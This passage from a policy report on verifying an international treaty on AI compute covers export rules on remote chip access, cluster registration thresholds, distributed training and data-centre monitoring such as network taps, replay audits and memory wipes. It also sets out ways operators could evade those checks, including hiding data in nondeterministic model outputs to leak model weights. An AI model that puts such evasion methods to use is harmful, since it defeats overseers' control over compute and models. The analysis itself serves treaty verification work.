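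The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That stops a provider from dividing one large tenancy among its own buildings to stay under the limit, although joint training across sites raises further problems. The limit does not combine tenancies with unconnected providers. The hidden project in Plan A's scenario has 500,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that much compute as H100s would take about 660 separate tenancies just below the limit, and somebody would probably notice well before the last one.

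Law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether the 12 million threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute provided to "a" company from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to "companies". If each customer has its own limit, one data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without needing a licence. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how compute should be added up toward the threshold. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

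In the example, the Chinese app company's 5,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 79 million, more than six times the limit. The rule applies even with a Japanese reseller in the middle, because it covers indirect access, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It also applies to chips that are already installed, so if a data centre later starts to provide restricted access, the hardware's owner or operator needs permission. Data centres that were providing such access before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue.

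The rule on missing information may be the most useful part for a future treaty. Exporters are supposed to obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything. This would give the Japanese reseller a reason to name its customers, since its supplier could otherwise lose access to new chips.

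Chips that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as the one that picks the next video in an app, don't need a licence if someone files the right notice. The exclusion doesn't cover recommenders that contain generative models, according to Legal 500. The invented video-app company could well qualify, but a provider that may not look inside its customer's machines would have to take the customer's word for it.

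The rule also introduces monthly reporting. American-owned companies can receive chips in Malaysia and four other countries without a licence if the supplier reports each transaction, including the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. National Law Review's list of required details doesn't include serial numbers. If a supplier reports 1,000 H200s in March and another company reports 1,000 in April, there might be 2,000 chips, or the same 1,000 might have changed hands inside the country. These reports would help a treaty body find owners, but it couldn't reliably count chips by adding up the reported quantities.

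### G42's voluntary framework

Some providers have offered their own controls in return for chips. The best-known is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Its past ties to Chinese suppliers worried American officials. It has since built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which controls access to its American hardware and is meant to satisfy American export rules. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. That is nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3 percent of the illustrative world stock.

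A framework of this kind can answer both questions because the same company keeps the hardware records and decides who may log in. It is also much quicker to set up than a treaty. However, it is weaker than inspection by a rival government, because G42 runs the data centres, writes the controls and depends on the result for its supply of chips. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips had a similar weakness.

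American policy now relies more on such self-policing. In July 2026 the United States approved the UAE government and "certain companies" to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The November rule kept an exception for approved firms. Suppliers to approved firms no longer file licence applications, which would require them to describe the customer, so officials learn less about each shipment.

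### Providers' objections

Cost is the weakest objection, at least for large customers. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour (an illustrative price), a tenant at the American threshold pays about $13 million a year, and a provider can afford to investigate a customer like that. But a provider with 50,000 small customers could spend a great deal on tracing their parent companies and learn almost nothing about the world's compute. The agency's paperwork estimates don't settle the cost of these checks, because they allow about half an hour for a licence application, which can hardly include getting a list of remote users from a foreign cloud company. A treaty could avoid most of the cost by requiring full ownership checks only for customers above a certain size, and just a name and a monthly total for the rest.

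Privacy is a more serious worry, because competitors would learn even more from a record of who rents how much than from a chip count. The usual reply is that the register needs identities and amounts, not data or code, and that central banks have kept similar secrets about borrowers for decades. That reply is convincing if a neutral treaty body holds the register, but much less so under the present American rules, which give a US government agency details of Chinese companies' computing. China would hardly accept that without the same access to American companies' rentals.

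The providers have a good case on jurisdiction. In 2009 the Commerce Department's export agency advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but it had not become law when the agency issued its rule.

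The agency calls the rule a logical extension of its controls on selling chips to Chinese companies. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers the agency cites, including faster development of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These dangers are reasons to want the power, but they don't show that Congress has granted it. The legal argument would have to rest on the agency's much clearer authority over supplying or transferring chips, which is what the licence formally covers.

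The agency's reading of its 2023 rule could also discourage honest declarations. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the agency says the rule already banned supplying chips to third countries to be rented to Chinese companies, which surprised many firms that had thought the business was legal. Morrison Foerster considers the agency's statements about past deployments contestable. But if they hold up, a data centre in Johor that names its Chinese tenants may be admitting to three years of violations, and its lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. A treaty would need an amnesty for past rentals as well as for smuggled chips.

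Most of the jurisdiction problem would disappear if the country where the chips are located collected the records under its own law. Malaysia can require any data centre in the country to name its tenants, whoever made the chips. The US rule covers only chips that fall under American export law, so it doesn't apply to a data centre full of Huawei hardware.

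## Tracking small clusters, linked sites and consumer hardware

Many organisations keep only a few dozen AI chips in a server room. Whether these small clusters belong in the register depends on how much compute they contain in total, and on whether chips scattered across many sites can do the work of a large data centre.

### How the number of sites grows

MIRI's assumption that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution makes it possible to estimate how many sites a given limit would bring in. Suppose the number of sites above a certain size is proportional to one divided by the square root of that size. Cutting the limit by a factor of 100 then brings in roughly ten times as many sites. Suppose also that the largest site has 500,000 H100-equivalents, like Abilene in spring 2026, and that the smallest has one. For the illustrative stock of 30 million, the results are:

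| Register sites above (H100-equivalents) | Sites | Share of compute covered | Average size of the sites added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 365 | 86.0% | 71,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,280 | 95.7% | 3,200 |
| 100 | 4,190 | 98.7% | 320 |
| 16 | 10,560 | 99.6% | 40 |

Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 16 H100-equivalents would add about 9,300 sites but only 3.9 percent of the compute. Most of the new sites would be places such as university departments, hospitals that analyse scans, and small firms that adapt models for their customers. Some would be resellers, whose stock could rise above the limit and fall below it within a week. To cover 99 percent of the compute, the limit would have to be about 65 H100-equivalents, and all of the roughly 5,200 sites above it would have to comply.

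These numbers depend heavily on the tail of the distribution. If the exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5 (the square root), a limit of 16 brings in about 37,000 sites and still misses 2.6 percent of the compute. Nobody has good enough data on small clusters to rule that out. Epoch AI has a similar problem counting AI models. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but warns that at a threshold as low as 10^23 FLOP, the total number of published models could easily be four times its projection.

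### Why scattered chips are hard to combine

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest distributed training runs. This implies that the largest models used roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s 1,200 years by the figures in MIRI's draft. A small site can run a finished model by itself, but it matters for frontier training only if it can work with many others.

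Training is usually split across chips by data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, trains it on its own part of the data, and then synchronises its changes with the other copies (*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). Ordinary training does this at every step, and each update is about as large as the model. For a model with 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), Epoch AI calculates that one exchange over a 60-megabit home connection would take about eight days. The full run needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

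Companies with large data centres can buy better connections between them. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, using some 3,000 GPUs, and kept more than 96 percent of the speed it got at a single site. Hyperscalers could link more sites through unused optical fibre already laid across the United States. A register therefore has to record which buildings share fast links, since two sites in different states may be one cluster for training.

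Low-communication methods make do with slow links by sending much less data. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site trains its own copy for many steps before it exchanges anything. DiLoCo's inventors found only a small loss of quality with as many as 500 steps between exchanges. Sites can also compress what they send. The method behind the Covenant-72B model, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe, works like this:

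1. Each participant trains for 30 steps and works out how far its copy has moved from the shared model.
2. It divides those changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the 64 largest in each block.
3. It sends each of the 64 as a 2-bit value plus a 12-bit position, which comes to 896 bits per block. The full block at 32-bit precision would be 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much.
4. It saves whatever it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round.

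For a 72-billion-parameter model, this shrinks an update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The exchange also happens only once every 30 steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of more than 4,000.

This traffic is far below the 25 gigabits per second at which MIRI's draft treats linked machines as one cluster. Covenant's participants could upload at about 110 megabits per second, less than 1/200 of that threshold. The draft's rule on chips that work together on a task would still apply in principle, but inspectors couldn't enforce it by inspecting the cables.

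Splitting a training run across sites takes more compute even when the links are good enough. According to Epoch AI, a run using DiLoCo needs about 1.5 times as much compute on eight sites as on one to get the same result. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single data centre, though nobody has tested that extrapolation.

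### The largest distributed runs

Covenant-72B is the largest distributed training run so far by compute, and anyone with the right hardware could join. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) reports on Pluralis-8B, which was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a model with more parameters than Covenant-72B. The DiLoCoX run used a still larger model, with 107 billion parameters, but 0G, one of the organisations behind it, calls the run a proof of concept. It lasted 4,000 steps on a small dataset, over a simulated internet connection.

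The table estimates compute with the standard approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and includes INTELLECT-1, an earlier run from 2024.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, no more than 20 at once, with 8 B200s each | 5 × 10^23 |
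| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330, mostly with consumer GPUs | 3 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single A100s | 7 × 10^20 |
| Grok 4, for comparison | Not public | Not public | One company | 6 × 10^26 |

Covenant-72B used less than a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and frontier runs have probably grown since. Its quality is respectable for its size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. The comparison with Llama 2 can't isolate the effect of distributed training on quality, because the data and training recipes were different too. A fairer test would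 be to train the same 72-billion-parameter model in one data centre.

Covenant's participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so their chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. But Lidin and colleagues capped each round at 20 contributors, whose chips together equaled roughly 360 H100s. A frontier run would need hundreds or thousands of groups that size, and the loss of quality grows with the number of participants.

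Orion-100B instead tested whether people can split one very large model among machines that each hold only a few of its layers. Training ran on 48 GPUs in five American data centres, at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data centre. Cruz and colleagues stopped it after two days to save money, when the model had trained on a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The run is therefore evidence about speed, but it provides almost no evidence about the quality of a finished model.

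Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, suit scattered hardware better. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which machines can do separately. More than 800 machines generated attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that they used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. A government with a modest central cluster could perhaps use small sites in this way, even if those sites couldn't train a model together from scratch.

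People can also train a model by taking turns. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came out of a 70-day competition in summer 2026. Independent participants each tried to improve the current best version, and each winning version became the next starting point. Only 203 of 2,163 attempts succeeded, so most of the work was wasted. But the method needed hardly any communication, and a treaty that defined a cluster as chips working together *at the same time* would not cover it.

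How far distributed training can grow depends mostly on how many chips its organisers can get. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute of the largest distributed projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Distributed training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, which Epoch doubted. The largest volunteer project ever, the protein-simulation network Folding@home, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The later runs in the table used less compute than Covenant-72B, so growth may already have slowed.

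All of these projects recruited participants in public. Covenant coordinated its run on a public blockchain, and Pluralis checked every machine before admitting it and recorded when each one was present. A treaty body could follow such projects by reading their websites. A secret project couldn't advertise for volunteers, so it would have to control the hardware itself, which somebody would have had to buy.

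### Phones, PCs and gaming cards

Plan A considers whether a government could use ordinary devices instead of AI chips. It estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world today, according to Astral Codex Ten. The estimate assumes that a highly motivated government has solved the technical problems of linking the devices and uses enough of them to make up for their inefficiency. Small chips have little memory and slow connections, so each one contributes much less than its arithmetic speed suggests.

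If the world has about 7 billion phones and computers (a round figure for illustration), 5 to 10 percent of them is 350 to 700 million, or one for every two to four people in China. Alexander concludes that even the Chinese government couldn't enlist that many devices in secret. That seems right, since owners would notice flat batteries and slow phones, and network companies worldwide would see the traffic.

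The estimate is less reassuring about gaming cards, because it averages over all devices and the best cards are much faster than the average. A top gaming card has perhaps a third of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. If a treaty counted such cards, an internet café with 50 PCs that each had one would be slightly above MIRI's limit of 16 H100s.

The Pluralis-8B run gives some idea of what gaming cards can do in practice. By Avraham and colleagues' figures, it processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 for every trillion FLOP per second of pooled capacity, so the pool had the capacity of about 41 H100s at 16-bit precision. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a data centre, so 330 contributors, with some help from Pluralis's own machines, did the work of about 26 H100s. At that rate, matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 1.3 million contributors, even if coordinating so many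 of them didn't reduce efficiency further.

A million gaming cards would be hard to hide, but a government could buy that many and warehouse them, and Plan A's estimate involves hundreds of times more devices. The treaty body should probably track sales of the fastest cards separately from sales of phones and laptops, and treat any bulk purchase like a purchase of AI chips.

Because the safety margin could shrink, Plan A suggests considering one or both of two measures if consumer hardware production seems on track to reach about twice its current level. One is cap-and-trade, in which governments limit the total number of capable chips and manufacturers trade permits to make them. The other is to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, without limiting how many of the redesigned chips are made. At current growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven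 economic boom could bring that forward. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but buyers might pay a tax for a while, which Alexander considers a real drawback of the plan.

Redesigning the chips may be harder than taxing them. In 2021 Nvidia designed some gaming cards to slow down when they detected that they were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia then accidentally released a driver that lifted the restriction on one model, and by the following year other people had found ways around it on most of the cards. A restriction built into the hardware might last longer. But games increasingly use AI to draw their graphics, so designers would have to block AI training without blocking the very similar arithmetic that games need.

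Doubled production also may not be the best trigger, because better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. Suppose research cuts the compute needed for a model of a given ability to a third each year (an illustrative rate). After two years, someone could train a model as good as today's best with 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the world's devices, even if the number of devices hadn't grown. Because research is public under Plan A, a hidden project could use every improvement. Officials could account for both algorithms and production by basing the trigger on how many devices a dangerous model would need and recalculating that number every year.

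### Where to set the limit

The case for a low limit is that it would force a cheat to involve many more people. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could fit into 500 sites if the limit were 1,000 H100-equivalents, but would need more than 31,000 sites if it were 16. Each extra site has an electricity bill and staff who might talk. Splitting the chips among more sites would also make them less useful for training. If Epoch's figure for eight sites extrapolates, the compute penalty would rise from about 3.4 times to 7.5 times.

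The right limit also depends on what a treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress, so their draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B, the largest distributed run so far, used about half that much. Each participant in the run had 8 B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents, which is just above the draft's limit of 16 and far below 1,000. A halt with a limit of 1,000 would have missed every participant. Under Plan A, a run of that size would hardly matter.

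The usual objection to a low limit is that it would burden thousands of harmless organisations. Inspectors' time is not the main difficulty. If each visit took two inspectors two days, including travel, yearly visits to all 10,560 sites in the illustrative distribution would require about 210 full-time inspectors, fewer than the IAEA employs. Visiting 37,000 sites would require about 740, which would be expensive but possible.

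The intrusion on small owners is harder to justify. A hospital with 40 chips has about a millionth of the world's compute, and its machines store patient records. A two-person start-up has nobody to deal with inspectors. If governments made thousands of such owners accept foreign inspectors, they could lose public support for the whole agreement over a few percent of the compute. A limit of 64 chips could be a compromise, because it covers about 99 percent of the compute in the illustrative distribution with half as many sites as a limit of 16. But 64 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, whereas 16 would take two years.

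Governments could reduce the burden by setting a lower threshold for registration than for monitoring. Every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents would submit a yearly list of serial numbers, which officials would compare with sellers' records. Only sites with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have monitoring equipment, and inspectors could visit a random sample of the rest. If 1 percent of the small sites had filed false lists, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by visiting 300 sites.

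That would do well on declared compute and poorly on monitored compute. In the illustrative distribution, sites with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents together hold 1.3 million, or 4.3 percent of the world's stock. To monitor 99 percent of the stock, governments would have to install equipment in thousands of small server rooms or, as MIRI prefers, persuade the owners to move their chips into larger buildings.

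## Fitting existing data centres with monitoring equipment

Once chips are in declared buildings, engineers still have to install monitoring equipment around machines already in use. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, sets targets for this retrofit. It should cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent, and take weeks or months, which rules out waiting for newly designed chips. At an illustrative $30,000 per H100-equivalent, a rack with 100 of them is worth $3 million, so the 1 percent target allows about $30,000 per rack for monitoring equipment.

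A hypothetical data centre with 375 racks illustrates what the work would involve. Sixty are modern racks that each hold 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The other 315 each hold four older servers, with eight H100s per server. Together they contain 14,400 chips, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, and each kind of rack provides roughly half of that computing power.

| Step or device | What it proves | What the operator must provide | Readiness |
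|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Which machines and cables the site has | Plans, and access to every room | Possible now |
| Chip count | The declared chips are present and working | Serial numbers and short pauses for tests | Possible now |
| Seals and cameras | Nobody has opened or moved a machine unseen | Repairs on camera | Mature, but not enough alone against a state |
| Location checks | A chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Software on each server | In use on some Nvidia chips |
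| Network taps | The operator hasn't altered its record of past traffic | Access to cables, and stored traffic | Parts on sale, full device not built |
| Traffic limits | Racks can't exchange enough data for ordinary training | Giving up fast links | Possible now where no training takes place |
| Replay | The declared program produced the recorded output | Reproducible software and some spare chips | Software exists, audit system doesn't |
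| Memory wipes | A machine has kept almost nothing from earlier work | Idle time | Early experiments |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same as replay, without showing the data | A great deal of extra computing | Too slow for routine use |

### Survey, chip count and seals

A network tap records only the traffic on the cables it is attached to, so surveyors would begin by listing every way that data could leave the building, including wireless signals and drives that someone carries out. Cankaya's design adds sensors that detect suspicious radio and sound emissions and send the verifier only an alarm. The surveyors would also decide where the monitored area ends. If the two kinds of rack share storage, for instance, the boundary has to enclose both.

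Software can list the serial numbers of all 14,400 chips in minutes, but the operator controls that software, and a smuggler has shown American inspectors dummy servers. Inspectors would therefore open some machines themselves. They could check all 60 modern racks and a random 300 of the 1,260 older servers by reading the serial numbers and giving the chips a calculation that only genuine ones could finish in time. If 1 percent of the older servers were dummies, the inspectors would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one.

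They would then seal the racks and point cameras at them. Inspectors already use seals and cameras at nuclear stores, but AI hardware needs more frequent repairs. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, technicians would have to break and replace about two seals a day.

Cankaya considers seals and cameras helpful but doubts that any seal will fully withstand a highly capable state in the near future. The design therefore assumes continuous physical monitoring, possibly with guards of diverse backgrounds, and the operator may ask for mixed teams of inspectors who watch one another. Continuous monitoring could take far more people than the inspections. If each of the 1,280 sites with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents needed an illustrative 20 guards to cover all shifts, the treaty would need about 25,600 guards.

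### Location checks

Between visits, the verifier can check over the network that a chip hasn't been moved far. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip installed in Johor hasn't been moved to China, whose nearest coast is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

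The check gives only a maximum distance, and a slow reply may just be due to a busy network. It also locates whatever device holds the key, so the key must be very hard to remove from the chip.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses response times and server data to judge whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run the free tool if they are based outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Owners install an open-source program that reads data from the chips without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*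 (2026) explains that Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The tool also runs on the older Hopper generation, but without that proof. In the example, it could authenticate the 4,320 chips in the modern racks but not the other 10,080.

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, or 0.3 to 0.8 percent of the illustrative world stock, depending on the chip generation. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to cooperate. A treaty body couldn't adopt the system as it stands, because it works only on Nvidia's chips and, as with Megaspeed, Nvidia runs the checks itself. The body could run its own timing servers, but it would still depend on chipmakers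 for the keys.

### The US Chip Security Act

American law may soon require location checks or something similar for chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker needed to agree to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it hadn't done so by December 5.

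The Chip Security Act may not lead to much tracking. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Location signals would qualify, but so would periodic visits to the customer. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that these visits needn't be random or at short notice, so a customer might have time to prepare. The committee's version also doesn't require tracking technology or remote shut-off, and it lets the Commerce secretary waive some rules. Eastland's sources say the bills attached to the defence package changed little in the final negotiations.

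In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Its decision two weeks later to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers makes Foster's account easier to believe.

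Even a strict version of the Act would not cover most of the world's AI compute, because it applies to chips abroad and about 72 percent of AI compute is in the United States. Based on the committee's wording, the Act also does not seem to cover chips that are already abroad unless someone moves or resells them.

### Network taps and replay

The main proposal for finding out what the chips are doing is to fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre, then rerun a small random sample of the work.

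The fingerprint is a hash, a short number calculated from the data. Changing even one bit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The verifier can therefore keep the hashes without learning what customers asked or what the model answered. If the operator later produces a false record, its hash won't match the one the verifier kept.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a "secure gateway" for the point where a data centre's network meets the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could hide a message, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. Combined with the replay system in Cankaya's working paper, it would work like this:

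1. The gateway hashes the contents of the traffic, one group of packets at a time.
2. The operator and the verifier both receive each hash and note the time. The operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator takes the matching data into an isolated auditing room in its own building, along with a record of the model, software and settings that produced it.
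5. Computers in the room confirm that the data match the hashes, then run the same computation again.
6. If the outputs match and the work was of a permitted kind, only a confirmation leaves the room.

The sample can be small. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier replays *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Replaying 3,000 answers gives a 95 percent chance of catching an operator that has falsified 0.1 percent of them, whether the site produces a million answers a day or a billion. An operator that falsifies only a handful will probably go undetected, so replay is much better at detecting a large hidden workload than a tiny one.

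Replay can also help distinguish inference from training. The auditing room can reproduce a chatbot's answer using a fixed, approved model and at most a few megabytes of text. Reproducing one training step of a trillion-parameter model would also require the model's current weights and the optimiser state, which total roughly 10 terabytes. A rule limiting how much data each record may depend on could therefore allow ordinary inference and exclude most training. Researchers still have to show that such a rule would work against an operator that designs its workload to evade it.

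Taps at the edge of the building are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving unnoticed, though they don't prevent the work itself. Taps between racks could capture more of the work directly, but those links carry far more data and can't tolerate delays, so Cankaya's design starts at the edge.

### What a gateway would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic from a site with 100,000 Hopper chips would fill 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. At the same rate, the 14,400 chips in the example would need about €3.2 million of drives. These estimates are deliberately high, because they assume that each token travels separately in about 200 bytes of packaging and that the operator doesn't compress anything.

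Nobody has tested the complete gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. On the same assumptions, the example site would send over 1,000 times as much, about 46 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built devices that clean up packets on 100-gigabit links, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time.

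### Reproducible computation

Replay works only if running the same program twice gives the same result, and AI software often gives different results. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order often depends on how many requests the chip is handling. Occasionally the changed digit makes a model choose another word.

If auditors tolerate such differences, an operator could use them to hide information in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer, but the leak is still by far the largest gap that remains with the gateway in place.

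The remedy is to make the software add numbers in a fixed order. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published code that does this for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reportedly loses about 5 percent of its speed in its own training runs. That figure may not carry over to a busy chatbot service, where the number of requests changes from second to second. If it did, the world's 30 million H100-equivalents would do the work of 28.5 million. This known loss would be larger than the whole margin for undeclared chips.

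Mixed hardware makes replay harder. An H100 and a Blackwell chip can round numbers differently, so the auditing room in the example would need a few of each, or software that imitates them. A site with Google's or Huawei's chips would need its own versions of these. The taps don't depend on the make of chip, because they read only the data on the cable.

### Handling mismatches

An audit in Cankaya's design can fail in three ways. First, if the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check outright. Second, if the data match but the repeated computation gives a different output, investigators have to find out whether the cause was a false declaration or a technical fault. Third, the operator and the verifier each bring their own computer into the auditing room, and if the two computers give different results, no result leaves the room and both sides investigate.

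Innocent errors could be common at a global scale. If inspectors replayed 10 million records a day and one in a million failed because of an innocent error, they would have ten false alarms every day. Accusing a government each time would soon end the agreement. But if officials got used to dismissing alarms as glitches, a cheat could pass off a real violation as a glitch too.

A sensible procedure would first repeat the computation on a second machine, then check the original hardware, and request more data only if the mismatch persisted. Cankaya wants both sides to agree on such a sequence in advance and insists that it always end with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. The design leaves open the political question of who would make that finding if the two governments disagreed.

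### Limits on traffic between racks

At sites that only run finished models, a simpler option is to make training impractical. Large AI data centres usually have two networks. The frontend carries customers' requests and the model's answers, while a faster backend lets racks exchange the huge updates that training produces. Plan A proposes removing the backend at such sites. Inspectors can confirm the removal by checking that the cables are gone.

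The frontend may still be fast enough for training, so it needs a speed limit. With a limit of 10 megabytes per second for each rack, a trillion-parameter update at one byte per parameter would take 28 hours to send, far too long for ordinary training. The limit would be considerably less effective against low-communication training, because an update compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's would take about 46 minutes to send and wouldn't be needed at every step.

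A modern rack in the example might produce 144,000 tokens per second. As plain text, that is about 0.6 megabytes per second, well within the limit. Adding 200 bytes of packaging to every token would raise this to 29 megabytes per second, so the operator would have to send tokens in larger batches. Services that generate video need far more bandwidth and would require a separate arrangement.

The limit also doesn't prevent training inside a single rack, where the chips have their own fast connections. One modern rack holds about 166 H100-equivalents and could perform 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft MIRI treaty bans training, in about ten weeks. Traffic limits therefore suit Plan A, which mainly targets very large models, better than they suit a complete halt.

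### Memory wipes

Wiping a rack's memory at regular intervals would stop the rack from gradually building up a forbidden model. To wipe it, the operator fills the memory with numbers that take a long time to calculate. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random positions and allows too little time to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the numbers, which leaves almost no room for anything else. Afterwards, the operator loads an approved model.

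samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design. The best-known result is that a wipe takes about 24 hours, but that is an estimate and not a test on a full rack. The engineers filled a single one-terabyte drive, which took about an hour and 35 minutes because the drive slowed down sharply after the first few gigabytes. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take 15 times as long. Without the drives, the estimate falls to 43 minutes for one GB200 tray, the unit that slides into a rack. That figure is based on speeds measured with an H200 and a server processor. The engineers also ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory.

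Estimates of how much memory would escape a wipe differ enormously. samdorey expects less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes), mostly taken up by the software the machine needs to run. But solid-state drives also contain spare storage that the computer can't normally reach, and counting it across a full rack brings the total to more than 100 terabytes, enough to store many copies of a large model.

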